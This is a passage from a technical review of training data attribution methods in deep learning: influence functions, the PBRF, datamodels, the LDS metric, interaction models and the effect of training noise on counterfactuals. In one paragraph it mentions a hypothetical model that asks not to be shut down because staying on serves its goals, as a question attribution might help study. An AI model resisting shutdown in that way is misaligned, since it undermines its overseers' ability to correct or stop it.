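| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Subtracting the effect of extra training raises the correlation a great deal on every dataset, even though this comparison uses no Bregman divergence. So influence estimates carry information about how ordinary training would continue, and their agreement with the PBRF is not merely a product of how the PBRF is built. But on three of the four datasets, their agreement with ordinary training is clearly weaker than with the PBRF.

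### Why the predictions fade

Schioppa and colleagues reach a similar position by examining five assumptions behind influence functions, which concern convexity, numerical stability, the training trajectory and parameter divergence. They conclude that the problems with most of these assumptions, including convexity, can be fixed. The exception is parameter divergence, the drift between runs with slightly different losses, which makes influence estimates lose predictive power as training continues.

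A single direction in parameter space is enough to see how this happens. Let the curvature in that direction be $h$, and let $\eta$ be the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Start two runs from the same parameters, and give one of them a small constant push $g$ from the reweighted example. If the curvature stays the same, the distance between the runs after $t$ steps is

$$\delta_t = \frac{g}{h}\big(1-(1-\eta h)^t\big)$$

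When $h$ is positive and the steps are small, the distance settles at $g/h$, which is the influence estimate. When $h$ is negative, as it can be in a network that has not reached a minimum, the distance keeps growing. With $h=-1$ and $\eta=0.1$, it is about $g$ after seven steps and 116 times $g$ after 50. An influence estimate with a damping constant of 2 equals $g$, which is close to the distance after seven steps but less than 1% of it after 50.

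In a real network, the distance grows at different rates in different directions, and the curvature changes as the runs separate. The estimates then get the ranking of the effects wrong as well as their size.

In their experiments, BERT classified film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, and ResNet classified CIFAR-10 images. In both cases, the influence functions' predictions lost their accuracy as training went on. Since the drift occurs even in deterministic training, averaging over random seeds would not remove it.

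If the estimates hold only for a short time, they should still be useful for short interventions. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by finding the training examples that influenced a wrong prediction and fine-tuning the model on them for at most 50 steps. This corrected wrong predictions in both language and image tasks.

A developer can use this result directly to repair an existing model. It is weaker evidence about where the model's mistakes came from, because fine-tuning on relevant examples can fix an error even if those examples didn't help cause it.

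### When only the final model is available

Often nobody outside the developer can retrain a model. Wei and colleagues consider someone who has the training data and the finished model, but not the training algorithm or any saved versions from earlier in training. They argue that this person cannot measure what an example contributed, and propose asking instead how sensitive the finished model is to the example.

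As their reference measure of sensitivity, Wei's team continue training the model with and without the example, take the difference in its output, and average over many random orders of the data. This resembles the two-run method of Bae and colleagues, but adds averaging and records results at many points during training. In the experiments, they replaced the run on the full data with the mean of all the leave-one-out runs, because subtracting the full run left a bias that changed from epoch to epoch.

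They tested eight gradient-based methods on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and SST-2, with up to 100 random seeds for each comparison. Some are influence functions, and others, which they call first-order methods, compare the gradients of two examples and ignore curvature. They scored each method by the cosine similarity between its estimates and the results of further training.

We can use the formula for $\delta_t$ to estimate what happens in a steep direction with a curvature of 1 and a shallow one with a curvature of 0.01, when both get the same push, $g=1$, and the learning rate is 0.1.

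| Further steps | Shift in the steep direction | Shift in the shallow direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 63 |
| No limit | 1 | 100 |

A method that ignores curvature predicts equal shifts, which is exactly right after one step but less accurate as training continues. An undamped influence function predicts shifts of 1 and 100, which is right only after long training. A damping constant of 0.01 changes these predictions to 0.99 and 50, which match the shifts after about 700 steps. The damping constant therefore determines roughly how many steps of further training an influence estimate describes.

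The experiments matched this pattern in part. The plain dot product of two gradients started with some of the highest similarities of any method, but these fell as training continued. The influence functions computed with iterative solvers were steadier, and their similarity sometimes rose, but it never reached the peak of the methods that ignore curvature within the training that Wei and colleagues ran. All the methods had much lower similarities on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data.

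Averaging the results of further training over more seeds brought them closer to the estimates, mostly within the first 10 or 20 seeds. Part of the apparent error in a single comparison is therefore training noise. Even so, Wei and colleagues say that their results are not fully satisfactory, and that the gradient-based methods might count as similar to further training only when the methods ignore curvature and the training is short.

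This qualifies the reply of Bae and colleagues. Both studies used the Concrete and Energy datasets. On both, influence estimates had correlations above 0.9 with the PBRF when computed with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, but the estimates matched ordinary further training less closely. The two studies measured agreement differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, accurately estimating the PBRF does not guarantee an accurate estimate of what would happen if someone trained the model a little more.

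### What about a model that never saw the data?

Bae and colleagues acknowledge that the PBRF may not match retraining, but argue that the usual applications don't need it to. They relabelled a random 10% of a set of MNIST images, then ranked the images by how strongly each one influenced its own loss. Checking the top 20% of the ranking found more than 80% of the corrupted labels, whether the ranking used the PBRF or influence estimates. Checking a random 20% of the images would find about 20% of the corrupted labels.

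A person can confirm that an image is mislabelled by looking at it, without knowing what a retrained model would have done. Other uses do depend on the counterfactual. A company that wants to know whether its model could have answered a question without a newspaper's articles needs to know how a model trained without them would behave, but the PBRF describes a model that has already learned from those articles and then moves slightly away from one of them.

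Readers raised this problem after the work on large language models was published. One commenter on *Influence functions why what and how*, a LessWrong post that explains the method, asked why anyone should care about the proximal Bregman objective. The commenter wrote that leave-one-out retraining is what matters for interpreting a model, and asked whether one could still say that a model relied on a training example to produce an output.

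One commenter conceded in reply that the method misses some kinds of generalization. If some data caused a phase transition (a sudden change in what the model can do partway through training), the PBRF would not capture it. The commenter maintained that retraining from a point near the final model can still be informative. Another suggestion in the thread was that the scores may show what kind of useful information a model extracts from a certain type of data, even if they don't measure what would have happened without a particular example.

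That is a reasonable use, but it concerns what the finished model could still learn from an example, not how the model came to be the way it is. The same post gives a question that influence functions might help settle: whether a model produces requests not to be shut down because it has learned that staying on serves its goals, or because such requests are common in its training text. A list of influential texts could suggest which explanation is more likely, but establishing that the requests would disappear without those texts would require training a model without them.

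A commenter on Roger's post put the objection to the PBRF most directly, writing that learning to do well on an example and later learning to do badly on it "is not equivalent to never learning anything directly about it". The trained model fits the coffee receipt perfectly, for example, so the PBRF and the influence estimate both leave the two prices unchanged. Without the receipt, the price of a coffee would have been 3. We can't detect this kind of effect by correlating influence estimates with the PBRF, however high the correlation, because both start from parameters that the example has already shaped.

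The objection is strongest for data that matters early in training. An example might steer a network towards one solution but have almost no gradient once the network fits it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) likewise likens influence functions more to fine-tuning near the final parameters than to training from scratch. Methods that follow the whole training run, such as unrolled differentiation, are meant to capture these early effects.

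Roger concluded in 2023 that influence functions were mainly useful in practice for "formulating hypotheses" about which changes to a dataset would change a model's behaviour. He saw no strong evidence at the time that the functions could reliably predict the effects of those changes, and called for studies to test such predictions by removing the data and retraining the model.

In a later comment, he pointed to evidence that influence estimates computed with EK-FAC do predict some of what happens when a model trains on a random half of its data. The PBRF's definition gives no particular reason to expect this, but doesn't rule it out. Shared structure in the data could make a local estimate informative about models trained from scratch, but only retraining can establish whether it does for a given network.

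## Do datamodels predict retraining better, and why?

To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on different subsets of the training data, then fit a simple function that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. An influence function instead extrapolates from one trained model to models trained on other data. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park et al., 2022) introduced datamodels and found that they predict very well how removing training images changes the outputs of deep networks. The fitted function adds up one fixed number per training example, as summed influence estimates do, so adding up fixed scores can't be the only reason that influence estimates fail in deep networks.

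### Fitting a line to 300,000 networks

Each datamodel predicts the output for one target image. To build it, Ilyas and colleagues draw a random subset of the training set, usually half of it, and train a network on that subset from scratch. They then record the network's margin on the target image, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. After repeating this for $m$ subsets, they fit a linear function of which examples are in a subset $S'$:

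$$g(S') = \theta_0 + \sum_{i\in S'}\theta_i$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is what example $i$ adds to the predicted margin. If $f(S_j)$ is the margin after training on subset $S_j$, the fit minimizes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g(S_j)-f(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\theta_i|$$

The second term is the lasso penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that a prediction depends on only some of the training data. Without the penalty, a datamodel fit to 300,000 networks predicted the results of training on new subsets less accurately than one fit to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

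Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and 150,000 on random halves of FMoW, a satellite image dataset. Each CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one high-end graphics processor, so training all 300,000 would take about 59 days on a single processor. They used the same CIFAR-10 networks to fit a separate datamodel for each of the dataset's 60,000 training and test images.

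Training on random halves of the data makes better use of computing time than leaving out one image at a time. In 300,000 leave-one-out runs, each training image would be missing from only six. With random halves, each image is missing from about 150,000 runs and present in the rest, so every run helps to estimate every weight.

### Predicting the effect of removal

Ilyas and colleagues first tested the datamodels on new random halves of CIFAR-10. The correlation between the predicted margins and the actual margins, averaged over 100 networks per subset, was above 0.99. But this correlation pools all the test images, and some images have much larger margins than others, so a function that always returned each image's average margin would also score well.

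Predicting targeted removals is harder. For 300 CIFAR-10 test images, the team removed between 10 and 1,280 training images from the full training set and retrained up to 20 times. They chose the images to remove by the highest datamodel weights, by the lowest, and by three other attribution methods. The predicted effect of a removal is the sum of the removed images' weights. Its Pearson correlation with the actual effect was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 in a similar test on FMoW.

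These tests retrain models from scratch, so they bear directly on what a model would have done without the images. The CIFAR-10 datamodels also had to extrapolate somewhat, because they were fitted using half-size training sets but had to predict the effects of removing images from a full one. Mixing small and large groups probably raises the correlation, since removing more images usually has a larger effect. Mixing the five selection methods does not explain the high correlation, because it was even higher within each method.

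The team also looked for removals that the datamodels would predict wrongly. When they removed up to 10,240 images, a fifth of the training set, the predictions scattered more but still correlated strongly with the results. Removing up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with a weight of zero had a negligible effect, as predicted. Basu and colleagues lacked this check. They tested the 40 highest-scoring images, so they could not rule out large effects from images with scores near zero. The datamodels also predicted the effects of removals on a different network, ResNet-18, though less accurately.

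### Forty images or six hundred

Ilyas and colleagues then looked for small sets of training images whose removal would make networks misclassify a given test image on average. They removed the images with the highest datamodel weights in groups of increasing size, retrained, and estimated the size at which the average margin fell to zero. They added 20% to this estimate for safety. Removing fewer than 40 training images was enough for a fifth of the test images, and removing 250 or fewer was enough for about half.

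Using the best of the other methods to choose the images, they estimated that the same fifth would require removing more than 600 images. Both numbers are upper bounds, since a smaller set might also work. The numbers measure how well a method finds influential groups, which is different from how accurately it predicts the effect of a given group.

The comparison is weaker evidence against influence functions than it appears, because the influence baseline applied Koh and Liang's approximation only to the last layer of one trained network. It therefore ignored how removing an image would change the earlier layers. The figure of 600 probably doesn't come from this baseline either, since the images TracIn selected had the largest average effect on the margin of any baseline, followed by those selected by a simple measure of similarity between images inside the network.

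The influence scores also came from only one network, while the datamodels came from 300,000. To see whether averaging would close the gap, Ilyas and colleagues averaged the similarity measure over 1,000 networks, which made no noticeable difference, but they describe no such test for influence functions. Their influence scores also measured the loss, while the search depended on the margin, and Li and colleagues found that the choice between such measures can change a ranking considerably. The experiment is strong evidence that datamodels can find influential groups, but it doesn't establish how well a carefully computed influence function would do.

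### A different kind of influence estimate

Another comparison by Ilyas and colleagues is easy to misread because its "influence estimates" involve no gradients. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used these estimates in 2020 to study memorization. Like datamodels, their estimator requires training networks on random subsets of the data. The influence of a training image is the share of networks trained with it that classify the target correctly, minus the same share for networks trained without it.

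Ilyas and colleagues prove that these differences are proportional to the weights of a linear datamodel fitted to correctness without a lasso penalty, provided each subset contains half the training data and the number of runs is unlimited. They then changed one part of the method at a time to see what made their own datamodels more accurate.

| Fitting method | Networks | Recorded output | Rank correlation | AUC |
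|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Correct or not | 0.028 | 0.529 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Correct or not | 0.053 | 0.555 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Margin | 0.213 | 0.653 |
| Lasso | 100,000 | Margin | 0.320 | 0.724 |

The AUC is the chance that the prediction is higher for a network that classifies the target correctly than for one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The correlations are far below 0.99 at least partly because they are calculated separately for each test image, so differences between images no longer raise them.

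The largest single gain in both columns came from recording the margin instead of correctness. For more than 30% of CIFAR-10's test images, the networks were either all right or all wrong, so correctness gives a datamodel nothing to learn from, while the margin still varies. Influence functions can use the margin too, so this part of the advantage does not depend on retraining.

### The two duplicates again

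*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) points out that influence functions and datamodels are both additive. Two additive methods can still give very different predictions, as the case of the two identical documents shows.

Suppose each random subset includes A and B independently with probability 1/2. When A is present, the behaviour is always 1. When A is absent, it is 1 only if B is present, which happens half the time. Including A therefore raises the average behaviour from 1/2 to 1, and a linear fit with no penalty gives each document a weight of 1/2 and has a constant of 1/4.

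| Documents in the training set | Actual behaviour | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1.25 |
| A only | 1 | 0.75 |
| B only | 1 | 0.75 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |

Every prediction is off by 0.25, but the errors in the first and last rows cancel, so the datamodel correctly predicts that removing both documents lowers the behaviour by 1. It wrongly predicts that removing one document lowers the behaviour by 0.5, when doing so changes nothing. Leave-one-out scores correctly predict the effect of removing either document alone, but not the effect of removing both.

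We can compare the datamodel with an influence function using the trained model from earlier, whose score for the answer was 0.8 with two copies of the document, 0.667 with one and 0 with none. A datamodel fitted to these values gives each copy a weight of 0.4.

| | Influence estimate | Datamodel | Actual fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one copy | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| Remove both copies | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

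The influence estimate is closer than the datamodel's when one copy is removed, but the datamodel is exact when both are removed. The influence function uses the slope of the curve at the full dataset, where a small change in weight has little effect. The datamodel fits a line across training sets with two copies, one copy and none, so it accounts for the steep fall when the last copy is removed.

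Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, derive a formula that connects the two methods. They study whole training tasks, but the algebra is the same for single examples. Let $F(s)$ be the behaviour when the units of training data have weights $s$, and let $M$ be the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to those weights at the full dataset. If each unit enters a subset with probability $p$, the datamodel's weights are approximately

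$$\theta \approx \nabla F(\mathbf{1}) - (1-p)\,M\mathbf{1} + \frac{1-2p}{2}\,\mathrm{diag}(M)$$

The influence function computes the first term. The other terms come from curvature and from interactions between units, so the two methods agree when those terms are small. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a classification problem with a nearly linear response. The datamodel's weights had a correlation of 0.98 with leave-one-out retraining, and the influence estimates had a correlation of 0.97.

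For the two documents, the formula raises the influence estimate from 0.08 to 0.144, well below the datamodel's 0.4. It is accurate only if third derivatives are small, and they aren't here because the score curves too sharply when the last copy is removed. A second-order correction computed at the full dataset therefore can't always replace retraining on much smaller subsets.

### How much of the data to keep

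The prediction for joint removal was correct partly because each subset contained half the data. If each copy enters a subset with probability $p$, adding one of $c$ copies changes the yes-or-no behaviour only when the other $c-1$ are absent, so each copy's weight is $(1-p)^{c-1}$. Removing all the copies always lowers the behaviour by 1, but the predicted fall is the sum of these weights, which depends heavily on $p$.

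| Fraction of data kept | Predicted fall, two copies | Predicted fall, ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.00004 |

A datamodel fitted on random halves of the training set would miss almost all of the effect of removing ten copies of an example, because a random half nearly always contains at least one of them. Smaller subsets reveal the effect but can overstate it. As the fraction kept approaches 100%, the weights approach the leave-one-out scores, which are zero for these copies.

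Ilyas and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real images. For one CIFAR-10 test image, datamodels fitted to 10% subsets of the training data found a set of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted to half-size subsets missed. The researchers also simulated a linear regression in which some features were common and others rare. Small subsets gave better predictions of the effect of removing all the examples with a common feature, while large subsets gave better predictions for rare features.

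A drawback of small subsets is that the datamodel's weights describe how data affect a much less accurate network. Networks trained on 10% of CIFAR-10 classified only 72% of test images correctly, compared with 90% for half the data and 93% for all of it. The best subset size depends on the removal someone wants to predict, and it may be hard to choose without knowing how many near-duplicates the data contain.

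### What a weight means

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, prove that the weight of an example in a linear datamodel with no penalty is exactly its average effect over random subsets:

$$\theta_i=\mathbb{E}_{S}\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\setminus\{i\})\big]$$

The weight of 1/2 for document A is therefore correct as an average. Removing document A changes the behaviour by 1 when B is missing and by 0 when B is present. Leave-one-out retraining measures only the case where every other example is present. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions estimate something other than the result of leave-one-out retraining. The same is true of datamodels, but their average comes from models that researchers trained from scratch, some with the example and some without it.

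The same theory gives the error of the best linear fit. It writes the behaviour as a constant, plus a term for each example, plus terms for pairs and larger groups. Let $a$ and $b$ be $+1$ when A and B are present and $-1$ when they are absent. The behaviour in the two-document case is then

$$\frac{3}{4}+\frac{1}{4}a+\frac{1}{4}b-\frac{1}{4}ab$$

A linear datamodel keeps the first three terms and has to drop the last. Its mean squared error is 1/16, the square of the dropped coefficient, which matches the error of 0.25 in every row of the earlier table. In general, the mean squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the interaction terms.

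Saunshi and colleagues suggest why these terms might be small in practice. They expect models trained on two large datasets that share many examples to give similar outputs on a test example, and they prove that enough stability of this kind limits the size of the interactions. They also estimated the error of the best linear fit for 1,000 test examples, and for almost half of them it was less than 10% of the output's mean square. The fit looked worst for examples near the decision boundary, where the margin is close to zero.

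Some of that pattern follows from measuring the error as a fraction of the mean square margin, which includes the square of the average margin. If a margin averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the error can't exceed about 1% of the mean square, even if the linear weights explain none of the variation. An example near the boundary has a small average margin, so its percentage error doesn't shrink in this way.

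Their theory also helps explain why margins work better than probabilities. Suppose ten training images each add 1 to the log-odds of the correct class, which would be $-5$ without them. With all ten, the log-odds are $+5$ and the probability is 0.993. Removing one image lowers the probability by only 0.011, so adding up ten such effects predicts a fall of 0.11, but removing all ten lowers it by 0.987. The log-odds fall by 1 for each image removed, so the individual effects add up to the total fall of 10. Saunshi and colleagues prove that group effects add up exactly in models of this form. Whether they also do so in a real network depends on how close its margins come to this form.

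### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Hong and colleagues used to compare Hessians, comes from Park and colleagues, who turned the test on random subsets into a general measure of attribution methods. For attribution scores $\tau_i$ and $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of equal size, the LDS for one test example is

$$\mathrm{LDS}=\rho\left(\big\{f(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\;\Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\right)$$

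where $f(S_j)$ is the output on the test example after training on $S_j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Averaging over many test examples gives the method's overall score. Park and colleagues used 100 half-size subsets, trained five models on each to reduce training noise, and averaged over 2,000 test examples. This takes 500 training runs, which researchers can reuse to test any number of methods.

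In tests on image and text classifiers, datamodels had the highest LDS of the existing methods when computing time was unlimited, and influence functions scored much lower. Park and colleagues call the datamodel approach an "oracle" of sorts, because it fits its scores to predict the results of retraining on random subsets, which is what the LDS measures. They designed TRAK, a gradient method, to approach its accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. The LDS is now a common measure. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a method that needs no access to the model's parameters.

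The LDS does not measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. In the trained model with two copies, the influence estimates of 0.08 and the datamodel weights of 0.4 both rank the four possible training sets correctly. Both therefore get a perfect LDS of 1, even though the influence estimates predict only a fifth of the effect of removing both copies.

A high LDS doesn't guarantee good predictions for single removals either. For the yes-or-no behaviour, the datamodel's weights of 1/2 give predictions that have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual results across the four training sets, yet both single-removal predictions are wrong. Random halves of a large dataset also rarely leave out every copy of a document, so the LDS may not measure how well a method predicts the effect of removing them all.

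### Adding interactions

A datamodel can represent the duplicates exactly if it includes an interaction between them. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be 1 when the documents are present and 0 when they are absent. The behaviour is then

$$z_A+z_B-z_Az_B$$

The last term cancels the second document's contribution when both are present. This makes all four predictions correct, but the number of possible interactions grows quickly. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images form about 1.25 billion pairs, and 300,000 retraining runs are far too few to determine an interaction term for each pair without further assumptions.

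Zhang and colleagues use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two subsets are, so that they don't have to list the interactions. Their datamodel predicts the outcome for a new subset from the outcomes for subsets that differ from it by only a few units. Its residual error was lower than a linear fit's in all four settings they tested. On CIFAR-10, for example, the error fell from 4.4 to 1.0. To avoid retraining on every subset, they estimated the outcomes from the gradients of a pretrained model, with average errors of 0.4% to 2.4%. This saves a lot of computation, but it makes the datamodel depend on a first-order approximation too.

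Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, use the fact that many interactions can follow a simple pattern. With $c$ identical documents, the behaviour is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{c}(1-z_i)$$

Multiplying this out gives $2^c-1$ terms (1,023 for ten documents), but the compact form has only the constant 1 and a single product. Tensor network datamodels learn such compact forms. One version, TNDM-CP, sums a few products, and another, TNDM-TT, links small tables of numbers in a chain.

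Heidari and colleagues tested datamodels on a reasoning task in which the model had to combine several relations to answer a question. The training data had 24 groups. Some groups taught the same relation, so they could replace one another, while others were useful only in combination. The researchers trained a separate transformer from scratch on each subset of groups, then compared how well different datamodels predicted the results. The table gives the datamodels' errors after fitting to 1,024 subsets. The last column gives the error in predicting the result of removing every group that teaches one relation.

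| Datamodel | Error on new subsets | Error on joint removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.669 | 2.741 |
| Pairwise interactions | 0.348 | 2.125 |
| Sparse three-way interactions | 0.271 | 6.292 |
| Kernel | 0.257 | 2.100 |
| TNDM-CP | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.071 | 1.395 |

Datamodels with interactions predicted new subsets much better than the linear one, but the sparse three-way datamodel did more than twice as badly as the linear one on joint removals. Random subsets rarely leave out every source of a relation, so a datamodel can predict most of them well and still learn little about the effect of removing all those sources.

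Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have strong interactions, and the gains were smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different combinations of facts about sport and music, TNDM-CP explained 67% of the variation in the results and the linear datamodel explained 58%. On a set of news articles, simpler datamodels with limited interactions or a kernel did better than TNDM-CP for most amounts of retraining data.

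These experiments involved at most a few dozen groups of training data, whereas Ilyas and colleagues gave a weight to each of 50,000 images. Grouping the data makes it feasible to learn interactions, but a datamodel that only records whether a whole group is present can't predict the effect of removing one document from a group.

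## Is there a stable counterfactual when training is random?

Two networks trained on the same data with the same code usually differ because training starts from random parameters and takes the data in a random order. Some networks also switch off random units during training (dropout). A seed, the number that starts the random number generator, fixes these choices. The differences between runs with different seeds, called training noise, make the phrase "the model without this example" ambiguous. It could mean the model that the same run would have produced without the example, the average over many such runs, or the whole distribution of models that training could produce.

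### Three readings of the same removal

The earlier loss with two valleys shows how far these readings can differ. There, removing an example moved the minima at −1 and 1 about 0.01 to the right and moved the peak between them from 0 to −0.02. Suppose the seed picks a starting point uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

| What we measure | Actual effect of removal | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
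| The run that starts at −0.01 | +2.01 | +0.01 |
| Any run that starts outside the range −0.02 to 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| The average over runs | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| The share of runs that end near 1 | rises from 50% to 51% | stays at 50% |

Only the 1% of runs that start between −0.02 and 0 switch valleys, so the influence estimate is almost exactly right for the other 99%. But the runs that switch move so far that they account for two-thirds of the average effect, so the estimate is only a third of that average. It is also wrong about how the runs divide between the valleys.

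The average effect is also hard to measure. The end points have a standard deviation of about 1, so with independent seeds we would need about 9,000 runs with the example and 9,000 without it to make the average effect twice its standard error. Using the same seeds for both sets cuts this to about 180 pairs of runs, because both runs in nearly every pair end in the same valley.

### Single images against training noise

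*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) measured how often the effect of one training image stands out from the noise. They trained small image classifiers ten times on a full dataset and ten times without each image, and kept the last five saved versions from each run, which gave 50 models with the image and 50 without it. They used 150 handwritten digits from three classes of MNIST and 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, datasets small enough to test every pair of training and test images.

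For each pair they calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the training image had no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as a detectable effect.

| Network | Training data | What varied between runs | Mean p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 150 digits | Data order | 0.025 |
| Small CNN | 150 digits | Initialization | 0.331 |
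| Small CNN | 500 photographs | Initialization | 0.692 |
| Small CNN | 60,000 digits | Initialization | 0.761 |
| Vision transformer | 150 digits | Data order | 0.786 |

If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of about 0.5, so the higher averages suggest that this test is not exactly calibrated. The p-values are better read as a rough measure of noise than as probabilities. By that measure, initialization adds more noise than data order, and a larger network is much noisier than a small one. Pairs with a reliable effect appeared in every experiment with a CNN on the small datasets, though they were usually a minority. They were practically absent for the vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution scores only for pairs with a reliable effect.

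They also found that influence estimates did not correlate with the effects of removal even after averaging over the 50 models, so noise may not be the whole problem. The correlation was higher for the reliable pairs but still weak. The estimates agreed much better with the effect of one additional training step on the image, which fits Bae and colleagues' argument that influence functions describe a local change instead of retraining. However, ten seeds may be too few to average the noise away, so more runs might have revealed some agreement.

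A score that hardly varies between runs isn't necessarily reliable. One of the methods tested, the cosine similarity between two gradients, had a mean p-value of 0.003 on the digits, while the actual effects had a mean p-value of 0.331.

### Attribution for a whole distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the distribution of training outcomes as the thing to predict. Let $\mu_{\mathcal D}$ be the distribution of some measured output over training runs on the dataset $\mathcal D$. The distributional influence of an example $z$ is

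$$\mathrm{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(\mu_{\mathcal D},\,\mu_{\mathcal D\setminus z}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is a chosen measure of difference. It could be the change in the mean, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Which data count as influential depends on whether we measure the change in the mean or the variance of the output across training runs. In a small regression, removing one point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread out much more. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of two real datasets by how much they affected the output. The top tenth by change in mean and the top tenth by change in variance shared only 8% of their members on one dataset and 11% on the other, about what chance would give.

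To avoid retraining, they train several models on the full data, calculate a predicted shift for each one, and treat the shifted models as a sample from the distribution without $z$. Unrolled differentiation can supply the shift. It follows the derivative of the parameters through every step of training:

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_t H_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\,\delta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the rate at which the parameters change as $z$ loses weight, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ is the Hessian of the current batch, and $B$ is the batch size. The indicator $\delta_t$ is 1 if the batch contains $z$ and 0 otherwise. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, which shrinks in directions of positive curvature. The second term adds the effect of giving $z$ less weight in the current step.

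### When the influence function is the limit

In their main theorem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that over a very long training run, $r_t$ approaches the influence function's formula plus a part that lies along directions where the loss is flat. The theorem does not need the convexity that the standard derivation assumes, so the loss may have many minima.

The theorem also requires the run to converge to a local minimum, with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, but not so fast that training stalls. The gradients and Hessians must be smooth and bounded, and the parameters and $r_t$ must stay bounded too. At the minima, the curvature in any direction must be either exactly zero or above some fixed level, and the gradient of $z$ must have no component in the flat directions. Training must also converge quickly enough once it is near a minimum. Developers usually stop training long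 before it converges, so the theorem is at best approximate for a real network.

In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. They agreed more closely at smaller learning rates, as the theory predicts, and the flat directions contributed almost nothing.

But this result connects two derivatives, and neither has to match the effect of complete removal. In the example of the coffee and cake receipts, long enough training gives the same prices for any positive weight on the coffee receipt, so unrolled differentiation and the influence function both predict no change. Yet removing the receipt changes the price of a coffee from 4 to 3. In the two-valley example, both methods predict a shift of 0.01 for every run, while the average effect of removal is 0.03.

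A second theorem models the trained parameters as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution, which gives more probability to parameters with a lower loss. As the distribution concentrates on the points with the lowest loss, adding the influence estimate to each model becomes the best small shift for reproducing the distribution without $z$. This result requires the loss on $z$ to be the same at all of those points. In the two-valley example it differs between the valleys, so removing $z$ makes one valley more probable than the other, and no small shift can move a model between them.

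### Do averages agree with retraining?

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They trained a network on the concrete data with 500 seeds, then retrained it with 500 seeds after removing each of four examples. The correlation between the predicted and actual outputs was close to zero for individual runs, but approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

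The change is striking, but a correlation across four removed examples is weak evidence. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would have a correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9 about one time in ten. Also, the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, not an influence function.

*LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a compressed version of influence functions for large models, includes a broader test. It trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, on 1,024 text sequences and chose 50 of them at random to remove one at a time. It used 50 seeds for the full data and 50 for each removal, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared initialization and data order. Removing a sequence from a shuffled dataset would normally shift every later sequence, so the experiment deleted it from its own batch, which shrank from eight sequences to seven, and left the other batches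 unchanged.

After averaging over 50 seeds, the mean Spearman correlation across 487 test passages was 0.40 for the new method and 0.36 for an existing one. The removed sequences were not chosen for their high scores, so this is clear evidence that influence estimates contain information about the effect of removing a single sequence. Even with this averaging, the agreement was far from perfect.

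Another experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues compared predictions about particular runs with predictions about the average. They trained ten vision transformers on CIFAR-10, each with a different seed, and used influence functions to choose 5,000 images whose removal should lower the validation loss. Removing a separate set for each seed improved accuracy, but removing a single set chosen by average scores across the seeds improved it more. If the estimates had captured what was particular to each run, the separate sets should have done at least as well.

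The estimates are less informative about the rest of the distribution. In tests on small networks, only unrolled differentiation, not influence functions, could predict how removing data changed the variance between runs.

### Changing one row of one batch

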